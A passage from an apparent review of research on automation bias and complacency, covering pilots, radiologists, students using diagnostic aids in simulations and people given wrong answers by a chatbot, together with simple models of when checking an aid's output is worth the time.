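Trust and looking could still be related despite this count, because many eye-tracking studies are too small to detect a modest correlation reliably. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of 35 people would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding it statistically significant. A correlation of that size could therefore produce roughly the mixture of results that the reviewers found. Trust ratings would also be of little use for predicting how much an individual looks, since they would account for only 9 per cent of the variation.

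Small samples do not explain everything, however, because in some studies people who trust the automation more also look more. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, had 34 people use a simulated car that could drive itself part of the time but sometimes handed control back. People with higher trust looked more often, and for longer, at the displays inside the car. This need not contradict the other findings, because a driver looking at a screen inside the car is not looking at the road. The same glance could count as more attention to the interface and less checking of what the car is doing. Whether trust appears to increase or reduce attention may therefore depend on which part of the scene the researchers measure.

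Researchers can also measure the order in which people look at things. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed eye movements from the same kind of gauge-monitoring task that Parasuraman used. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where a person will look next. The usual formula is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

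where p(i) is the proportion of looks that go to display i, and p(j|i) is the probability that a look at display i comes just before a look at display j. With three displays, someone who always looks at the joystick window, then the fuel, then the gauges has an entropy of zero, because each look determines the next. Someone who is equally likely to move to either of the other two displays has an entropy of one bit.

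Yamani and colleagues found that people with higher trust moved their eyes more randomly, as measured by entropy. They found this only for trust based on the automation's performance, not for trust based on how it works or what its designers made it for. Perhaps people who thought the monitor was doing well stopped checking the displays in a regular order. But entropy is a poor measure of how much anyone looked at the gauges. Someone who ignored the gauges and switched back and forth between the joystick and the fuel would score zero, as would someone who checked every display in a regular order. The result therefore links trust to the pattern of attention but doesn't show that trusting people monitored less.

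The same eye movements may also reflect different states of mind in different situations. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 54 people judged factual claims with correct AI advice, incorrect AI advice or no advice. The relation between their eye movements and their own ratings of mental effort and confidence differed across these conditions. Someone may look at a passage for a long time because the evidence is difficult, because they are working out what the advice means, or because the two conflict. The study did not compare eye movements with trust from moment to moment, but it gives a reason to doubt that the same amount of looking always indicates the same degree of trust.

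### Why ratings and behaviour may differ

One possible explanation is that participants in the constant-reliability experiments, when asked how much they trusted the system, may reasonably have judged it by how well it usually worked. The varying monitor alternated between catching 88 per cent and 56 per cent of malfunctions, an average of 72 per cent. If half of the constant group had a monitor that caught 88 per cent and half had one that caught 56 per cent, that group's average was also 72 per cent. The average answer would then have been the same in both groups.

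The groups differed in how well people could predict the next ten minutes. People whose monitor had missed seven malfunctions in every period could expect it to miss about seven more, while those whose monitor had missed two and then seven could only find out what it would do next by checking. How closely people watch a system may therefore depend on how uncertain they are about it as well as on how good they think it is, and a single rating of trust combines the two or leaves out the uncertainty. This is one possible interpretation of the results, which the experimenters did not test.

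Other demands can also override a person's opinion of the monitor. Someone whose fuel tank is running low will probably deal with the pumps before looking at the gauges, even if they think the monitor is poor, while a person with only the gauges to watch will look at them even if they think it is excellent. Trust has little effect on monitoring in either situation, so a study that includes many such moments will find a weak correlation between the two. The effect should be clearer when people are free to choose where to look. Even then, looking less at a reliable system may be a sensible use of limited attention.

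Timing also matters because people usually rate their trust at the end of a session or between blocks, but decide where to look many times a minute, mostly without thinking about it. A participant who caught a failure in the last minute may give a low rating that poorly reflects their trust over the previous half hour. Someone who missed every failure may give a high rating, but their poor monitoring could have caused that trust rather than resulted from it.

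None of these experimenters changed trust while keeping the system and the workload the same. The results with constant and varying monitors show that performance can affect supervision without a matching change in the trust people report.

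## Pilots and radiologists given wrong advice

An airline pilot knows how an engine fire shows up on the instruments, and could notice a wrong warning that a student in a simulated cockpit might accept. Likewise, a radiologist can read a scan without help, and could notice a wrong diagnosis. To test whether they do, researchers have given professionals aids that were sometimes wrong, along with enough information to discover the mistake.

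### Engines shut down in the simulator

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports how airline crews handled an engine problem in a flight simulator. Seventy-five per cent of the crews using an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a paper one.

These groups were very small. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what was probably the same simulation, with twelve crews from one airline and three kinds of checklist. One was paper, one was electronic and required the crew to acknowledge each item, and one ticked off completed items automatically. If each kind went to four crews, the percentages represent three of four crews versus one of four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

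Mosier and colleagues worried that electronic checklists encourage crews to judge the aircraft's condition by the list instead of by the aircraft's own systems. They had a similar worry about crews who did the steps from memory. In both cases the procedure becomes more automatic and the crew gathers less information, so the danger they described comes from routine as well as from computers.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits (*Automation Bias*, 1998). Sometimes the automation failed without an alert, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly, and the pilots could tell only from their other displays. They missed 55 per cent of these failures. Such misses are called omission errors.

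The simulator also gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. These did not support the warning, but every pilot shut down the engine, a commission error.

A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine because of a doubtful fire warning, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. But when the pilots described their decision afterwards, 67 per cent recalled supporting evidence that had not been there.

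They may have formed this false memory when the warning came on, or only when someone asked them to explain themselves. People who know that several signs usually occur together can easily remember seeing all of them when they saw only one. Pilots know which signs accompany a fire, so they may have filled in the others from their expertise.

This is a reason to be careful with people's accounts of their own checking. Two of the Royal Majesty's officers said they had occasionally compared the GPS with Loran-C, and they may have believed it. A false memory of checking also keeps people from learning from the episode, because a pilot who remembers confirming the fire sees no need to check more carefully next time.

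Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots with more flying experience were more likely to make omission errors. Pilots with long careers in modern aircraft have spent years using automation that nearly always works.

### Students with and without an aid

The pilot study could not show how many of the silent failures pilots would have caught without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that compared performance with and without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999.

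The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave wrong instructions about another six.

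Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six events it did not report, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent of students followed all six wrong instructions.

The professional pilots had higher error rates than the students on both counts, but their task was different and each faced only one false fire warning, so the figures do not show that pilots are worse at catching an aid's mistakes. They also give no sign that professional experience protected the pilots.

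The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but their average guess was 81 per cent. But those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. So a student could think the aid was rather unreliable and still leave the job to it.

Students who thought the aid had made more mistakes also tended to make fewer errors themselves. Doubt may have led them to check the aid, but students who checked would also have noticed more of its mistakes. Skitka's commentary interprets this result the opposite way, apparently by treating a high estimate of mistakes as a high opinion of the aid.

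### Mammograms and brain scans

Studies of radiologists test expertise differently, because the image they are already examining contains the evidence against a wrong suggestion. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied an early computer aid that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers with the aid and 19 others without it looked at the same 60 cases, 30 of which contained cancer. The researchers chose the cases so that the aid's output was wrong for half of the cancers.

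Readers without the aid detected 46 per cent of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with only 21 per cent for readers who used it. Those who used it may have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. Even the unaided readers missed more than half of these cancers, so the aid had failed on difficult cases, where readers most needed help. The two groups were made up of different people, so differences in skill might explain part of the gap.

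*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a later experiment that compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

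Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but when the AI was wrong, they still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The study compared accuracy when the AI was wrong with accuracy when it was right, not with accuracy without AI. The drop therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done without AI.

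In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied real errors by commercial software that looks for aneurysms on brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans the software had marked something harmless, such as a normal loop in an artery.

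| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly with right and with wrong suggestions (Dratsch and colleagues) | Harmless findings rated "certainly" not an aneurysm without AI and with AI that had marked them (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63% and 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60% and 47% |
| Most | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63% and 63% |

In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology. With the AI, they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with nine without it. The most experienced group, all certified neuroradiologists, showed no significant change in their ratings or recommendations.

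This looks like strong protection, but each group had only three people. The task may also have favoured specialists. A neuroradiologist has seen many looping arteries and can recognise one quickly, but choosing between neighbouring categories on the mammogram scale is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion might sway even an expert. The aneurysm study also tested false findings rather than missed ones, which Alberdi's readers had handled badly. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed the software was designed to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

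*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 per cent and the radiographers' by 4.3 per cent. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, so the study does not separate the effect of their skill from that of their scepticism. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that even expert clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice from a system they had been warned was unreliable.

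Skill seems to help most when a person can judge the evidence quickly and is already looking at it. The neuroradiologists were already looking at images of the artery, while the pilots had to turn from the fire warning to other instruments. Knowing how to read those instruments did not ensure that the pilots checked them. This explanation fits both studies, but no experiment has tested it by giving the same experts both kinds of task.

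People may also follow wrong advice without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for something the AI had marked, even when they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. An unnecessary scan is still a burden on the patient, but better checking would not prevent it.

Advice can also raise people's confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave several reasons for changing a rating after seeing the AI's output, including that it had helped them notice something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. These are the residents' own explanations, so they should be treated with some caution, given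 the pilots' false memories.

### Instructions, a second person and accountability

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways to get people to check the aid. Half of the teams had one person and half had two. The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They also required a third group to verify every instruction, but explained to this group that people tend to depend too much on such aids, and described omission and commission errors. For half of the teams, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

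Only the explanation clearly helped. Teams that received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for teams taught only that they must verify and 3.84 for teams taught that they could verify. Displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had no significant effect.

None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors. An order to verify the aid's instructions doesn't help when the aid gives none. The explanation did tell students to watch for events that the aid had not announced, but that required constant watching, whereas they could check a wrong instruction when it appeared.

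Adding a second person also didn't significantly reduce either kind of error. The co-pilots were supposed to help watch the displays, but the experimenters also gave them 75 multiplication problems, so they too had another task. Each person may also leave the watching to the other. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 48 teams of each size, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of half an omission error per team. Skitka mentions a separate study in which professional pilots flew in pairs and still made these errors.

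Making people accountable for their work is another possible remedy. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors. But when the same research group told some of the pilots in the 1998 study that they would be accountable, it made no significant difference. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. Or the pilots who felt accountable in the 1996 study may have been more conscientious and would have checked more anyway.

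Assigning accountability has worked better with students. In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students telling friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes than those with the better one, but only when they weren't held accountable.

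These results may just reflect greater effort. People who expect to justify their performance have a reason to look longer, remember more and guess less, whether or not a computer is advising them. To test whether accountability changes how people treat advice in particular, an experiment would also have to hold people accountable for doing the same task without an aid. If their performance improved just as much, the effect would have little to do with automation.

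Employers welcome fewer errors whatever the reason, but extra effort takes time and attention from other work, and people who keep it up for an hour in a laboratory may not keep it up for years.

### How often the advice is right

Experiments on wrong advice are designed to reveal harm, so they can make an aid look worse than it is. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder measured both the benefit and the harm of aids for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can each make a pilot lose control, but they require nearly opposite responses, and a pilot may have little time to tell which it is. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed how to respond.

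Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate, especially if the display told them what to do. Pilots whose display showed only where the ice was supposed to be still had to choose a response themselves, which may have given them more opportunity to notice that something was wrong.

The overall effect of an aid therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in a proportion p of cases, correct advice raises a person's accuracy by g, and wrong advice lowers it by h. The average change in accuracy is then

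(1 − p)g − ph

and the aid does more good than harm as long as p is less than g/(g + h).

In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 94 per cent of the 88 events for which it was right, compared with 82 per cent for students without it, so g was about 13 percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures. On the other 12 events, for which the aid was wrong or silent, students with it were correct 47 per cent of the time and students without it 99 per cent, so h was about 52 points. The break-even point is therefore close to 20 per cent. The aid failed on 12 per cent of events, so students with it did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7.

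This is a rough estimate for one task. It assumes that people would respond to each error the same way if errors were rarer, but they might check less and so be harmed more by each one. It also counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

Both the benefit and the harm can be greater for beginners. In the aneurysm study, the trainees found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81 to 66 per cent, though with so few readers this drop was not statistically significant. All three groups read the scans faster with AI.

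Experts can benefit too. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) when they had AI help. In the radiography study, the AI performed poorly but still improved overall accuracy among both students and qualified staff.

An aid can also be right about most patients even though most of its alarms are false. About 2 per cent of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose software finds 95 per cent of aneurysms and wrongly marks 10 per cent of scans from people without one. Among 1,000 people, it would mark 19 of the 20 who have an aneurysm and 98 of the 980 who don't. It would be right about 90 per cent of these people, but a trainee who ordered a follow-up for everyone it marked would order 117 follow-ups to find 19 aneurysms.

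## Operators deciding how far to check a diagnosis aid

An aid can be worth using even though it is sometimes wrong. Similarly, a person can be right not to check its advice even though checking would sometimes reveal a mistake. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this point as an objection to much of the research on complacency. Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments with John Lee, developed the objection in 2003.

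### How often an ideal operator would look

Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even a perfect supervisor can read only one display at a time and should look less often at a reliable one. They proposed working out how often an ideal operator would look at each display and comparing real operators with that rate. Moray called looking at the ideal rate "eutactic". An operator who looks less often is complacent, and one who looks more often is sceptical. A sceptical operator may catch more failures than an ideal one and still do the job worse, because the extra looks take time from something else.

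In the simulated cockpit, participants with a steady monitor caught about a third of the ten-second malfunctions, as many as someone could catch by glancing at the gauges every 30 seconds. Whether that is too few glances depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with a lapse in steering. But the group whose monitor varied caught far more without doing worse on the other tasks, so the steady group could probably have looked more often with little harm to their other tasks.

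The ideal rate of checking is hard to calculate outside a laboratory. It depends on how often the system fails, how quickly a failure does harm, how bad the harm is and what the operator gives up by looking. Engineers may have estimates for some of these, but an operator usually has to guess. Such calculations also tend to assume that operators will recognise a fault when they look at it, but people often missed faults when the gauges lay on top of their joystick display.

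### When a check is worth the time

The same reasoning applies to someone who receives finished outputs from a tool and can either use each one as it stands or check it first. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of a check. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

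p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, and the user loses an hour to each missed error. These figures are invented, but they show how the best choice changes as a tool improves.

| Outputs with an error | Average cost per output with checking | Average cost per output without checking | Cheaper choice | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
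| 10% | 4.2 minutes | 6 minutes | Check | 20 |
| 5% | 3.6 minutes | 3 minutes | Don't check | 50 |
| 1% | 3.1 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Don't check | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the user stops checking and misses more than twice as many errors. The user is still better off, because the average time lost falls from 4.2 minutes to 3. Someone who counted only the missed errors might conclude that the better tool had made its user careless.

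Checking is worth the user's time only while the tool's error rate is above the break-even point of 6.25 per cent. If the user stops checking at that point, more errors slip through than did at 10 per cent with checking, and this remains true until the tool's error rate falls to 2 per cent.

This assumes that the user bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that the user loses 20 minutes to a missed error and a colleague or customer loses the other 40. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a check now saves the user an average of only 1.6 minutes and still takes 3, so the user skips it. The average loss to everyone combined is then 6 minutes per output, compared with 4.2 if the user had checked. For any error rate between 6.25 and 18.75 per cent, skipping the check saves the user time but loses time for the group as a whole.

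Holding people accountable can make the person who decides whether to check bear some of the loss that would otherwise fall on others. It can also lead to too much checking, as with the radiologists who felt compelled to order follow-up scans they doubted were necessary. They would have faced the legal consequences of a missed aneurysm, while the patient bore the burden of an unnecessary scan.

The inequality may also explain why trust ratings predict checking poorly. A person's trust in a tool corresponds roughly to their guess at p, which is only one of the four quantities. Two people who trust a tool equally may check it very differently if one has more to lose or a quicker way of checking. If the check took one minute, it would be worth doing at error rates down to about 2 per cent, and some current designs are meant to make checking quicker.

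But users rarely know p, and those who don't check get little evidence about it. Even those who check every output learn slowly. In 100 checks they would find about four errors if the error rate were 5 per cent and about eight if it were 10 per cent, a difference that chance can easily hide. Each check therefore also helps the user decide whether to check next time, a benefit the inequality leaves out. A tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall may also be wrong much more often on difficult tasks.

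### The life-support simulation

To judge whether people check too little, researchers need to know how much people should check and what they actually checked. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology obtained both with a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system.

The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator then has to order the right repair and, with most versions of the aid, control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays on. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

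The operator can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent changes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, so the computer can log which ones each person opened. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, identified the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two actions to see how the system responded.

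This standard draws on Moray and Inagaki's idea of ideal sampling, but it covers only what an operator must look at to be sure of a diagnosis, not whether being sure is worth the time. In one of the experiments, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If a check took ten seconds and a wrong repair wasted two minutes, an operator would spend ten seconds on each check to save about six on average. An operator who cared only about time could reasonably skip it. But the experimenters had told participants to check every diagnosis, and a real crew would have much more to lose than two minutes. Complacency in these experiments therefore means checking less than the instructions required, which may or may not be less than was sensible.

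In the group's first experiment of this kind, participants tended to check less than the standard required, and 21 per cent followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only heard that the aid might fail, though still not perfectly. They were no more watchful than the others when the aid reported no fault.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the opposite kind of training with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. For half of the students, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure the students knew about both failures. The other half were also told that the aid could fail, but it worked perfectly during their training. In the test, the aid gave no alarm for the tenth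 and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute when nothing seemed to be wrong, compared with 14 for the others. The first fault that raised no alarm was overlooked by 18 per cent of them and 80 per cent of the others. But they did not check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, and 74 per cent of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

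This experiment gives fairly direct evidence that checking less leads to more missed errors. During the first nine faults, when the aid was working properly, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who followed it opened 49 per cent. The difference existed before the error appeared, so noticing the error can't have caused it. It could still reflect skill or diligence, because nobody assigned the students to check more or less. Also, a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

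### Opening the readings and missing the error

Manzey and colleagues found more such cases in a larger experiment with 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the others used one of three versions. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the operator agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, each version gave a wrong one.

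Until then the aids had clearly helped. Students using them identified close to 100 per cent of the faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without an aid, and were faster. On average they opened 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and this did not fall over two hours. They gradually stopped opening other readings that might have been useful but weren't necessary. This looks more like learning which checks are worth making than like carelessness.

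Students tended to skip the laborious checks. They completed 97.6 per cent of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex. With the most automated aid, they often left out the actions needed to tell two possible diagnoses apart. This version also carried out the repair, so they may have lost the habit of operating the system by hand. The results fit the cost term in the inequality, since the aid was equally reliable for simple and complex faults and only the effort of checking differed.

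When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using one (about 43 per cent) followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the information that showed it was wrong but still ordered the repair.

The students who followed the wrong diagnosis seem to have looked at the readings that contradicted it without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues compared how long the students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, those who would later follow the wrong diagnosis spent about as long as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis slowed down sharply, but those who followed it kept to their usual pace. If they had noticed the conflict and decided to trust the aid anyway, we would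 expect them to have slowed down too.

The timing doesn't prove this, because a person who noticed the conflict could have dismissed it instantly, and the others probably took longer because they had already noticed the error. Some students might also have read the figures properly without understanding what they implied. Manzey and colleagues thought this unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. But the four groups got between 13 and 19 per cent of their diagnoses wrong when they worked by hand at the start of the session, so their understanding was not perfect.

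In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid and warned them always to check its diagnoses. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected it. They then asked what the diagnosis had been, which readings the student had opened and how the important readings were related.

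Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, only one could report the information that contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for ignoring it. Three others said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. The last couldn't remember how two of the readings were related. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis were unable to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

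The three answers about the nitrogen flow are the most informative, because these students reported the figure they had reason to expect rather than simply forgetting the real one. They may never have taken in the real figure, or they may have filled in the detail afterwards to fit their decision, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. A questionnaire given after the decision can't show which happened, and a student who has just caught an error has a good reason to remember the reading that revealed it. Even so, the answers make it unlikely that these students deliberately weighed the contradictory readings and preferred the aid.

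An inattentive check takes about as long as a careful one but has a smaller d in the inequality. If d in the earlier example fell from 0.8 to 0.4, checking would no longer be worthwhile even when one output in ten was wrong. The user could then do better by checking less often but more carefully. Employers and researchers who count checks would see this as a decline.

### Trust and checking over time

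Reichenbach and colleagues expected the aid's repeated success to increase trust and so reduce checking. As long as the aid stayed reliable, checking less would do no visible harm, which would encourage people to check even less. They expected a failure to reduce trust and increase checking, and to have a stronger effect than a success.

They tested this by giving all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session and half of them another at the start. Within each half, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final error and others saw 20. The students who saw 20 rated their trust before each half-hour block and at the end.

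Trust ratings changed largely as expected. Among students whose aid had not yet failed, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply when the aid failed. Among students whose aid failed at the start, trust fell, recovered slowly, and fell again at the end without ever reaching the other group's level.

Students whose aid had not yet failed opened an average of 92.0 per cent of the readings needed to check its diagnosis, and this did not decline significantly as their trust rose. Those who met an early failure opened 97.4 per cent, and they kept doing so as their trust recovered. A single failure therefore seems to have affected students' checking for longer than it affected the trust they reported.

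This is evidence, though not decisive, against the simple explanation that growing trust steadily reduces checking, because here the same people rated their trust repeatedly while a computer logged their checks. Modest changes would be hard to detect in the narrow range between 92 and 100 per cent, and the students had explicit instructions to check. We also can't infer much from two hours in a laboratory about someone who uses a reliable tool every day for a year.

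### Is the first failure the most dangerous?

An operator who has never seen an aid fail has the least reason to expect a failure, so they might be most likely to miss the first one. In the 88-person experiment, 9 of the 44 students facing their first wrong diagnosis followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one before. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were only 11 errors in all. Bahner and colleagues found a similar pattern with missed alarms. Among students who had seen no failures in training, the share who overlooked a silent fault fell from 80 per cent the first time to 22 per cent the second.

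Reichenbach and colleagues did not find that students were more likely to follow a first wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Six of 22 students followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did after 20. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the difference was not significant, and a comparison of groups this small would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the error rate. The result doesn't support the idea that each success makes people more careless, but it can't rule it out.

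Experiencing a failure also protected people only against failures of the same kind. In Bahner's experiment, every student had already experienced at least two missed alarms when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, but most still followed it. The Royal Majesty's officers, likewise, had learned to recognise only the GPS failures that disturbed the radar map. Operators who have seen one function of an aid fail may still be unprepared for the first failure of another.

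Later failures can be dangerous too. People with a steady monitor in the simulated cockpit kept missing most of them, and some of Skitka's students followed every wrong instruction. How dangerous later failures are may depend on whether people find out that they have missed something. In the life-support simulation, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, and in Bahner's training sessions the experimenters told the students about the faults they had overlooked. In the cockpit, nothing showed people that they had missed a malfunction. People who never find out about a failure can't learn from it, so they may be about as likely to miss later failures as the first. No experiment described here has tested this directly. A direct test would give two groups the same series of failures and tell only one group what it had missed.

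*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments suggest that training can at least reduce it if people experience actual failures and not just warnings. But this training may also give people a false idea of the error rate. Bahner's students saw the aid miss two faults out of ten, and anyone who took that as typical would expect it to miss 20 per cent. If a real aid missed 1 per cent, they might watch it far more closely than necessary, at least until they had used it long enough to learn its actual error rate.

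Later failures can together cause more errors than the first, even if the first is the most dangerous single failure. At the rates from the 88-person experiment, a person has about a 20 per cent chance of following the first wrong diagnosis and perhaps a 5 per cent chance of following each later one. Over ten wrong diagnoses, the expected number of errors per person is about 0.2 from the first and about 0.4 from the other nine combined.

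## People given wrong answers by a chatbot

The students in the Berlin life-support simulation could open a reading that proved the aid's diagnosis wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually has only the reply. To check it, they have to leave the conversation, find another source and decide whether that source is right.

A chatbot's wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so the wording is little help in spotting errors. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may also be unable to judge the content.

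How easily people can check a chatbot's answer depends on the task. A programmer can run the code it writes, and someone who asks it to shorten their letter can compare the two versions. Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that chatbot users are often better placed to check answers than users of older decision aids, because they can look facts up, ask for a new reply or ask the chatbot to explain itself. However, only looking facts up brings in independent information.

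Blind people who ask an AI system about a photograph can't check the answer by looking at the picture. *Say It My Way* (2026) describes some who confirmed where an object was by walking over and touching it. Others compared the description with one from another AI tool, and one person was more confident when the system gave the same answer to repeated questions. Touching the object tests the answer directly, but a system that is asked again can repeat its mistake.

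### Puzzles that people could check for themselves

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer but contains everything needed to check it. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

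In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 had no chatbot. The other 238 had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, beside every puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

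The second figure leaves out the puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot. If we include those, people consulted it and accepted its answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. Many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Some of those who followed the chatbot would therefore have given the same answer anyway, and may have asked it only for confirmation.

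Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it got 31.5 per cent right, about 14 percentage points fewer than people without it. Where it was right, they got 71.0 per cent, about 25 points more. By the break-even formula given earlier, this chatbot would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 64 per cent of the puzzles. It was wrong on roughly half, so people with access to it averaged about 51 per cent, slightly better than people working alone. They could have done better still by checking its answers.

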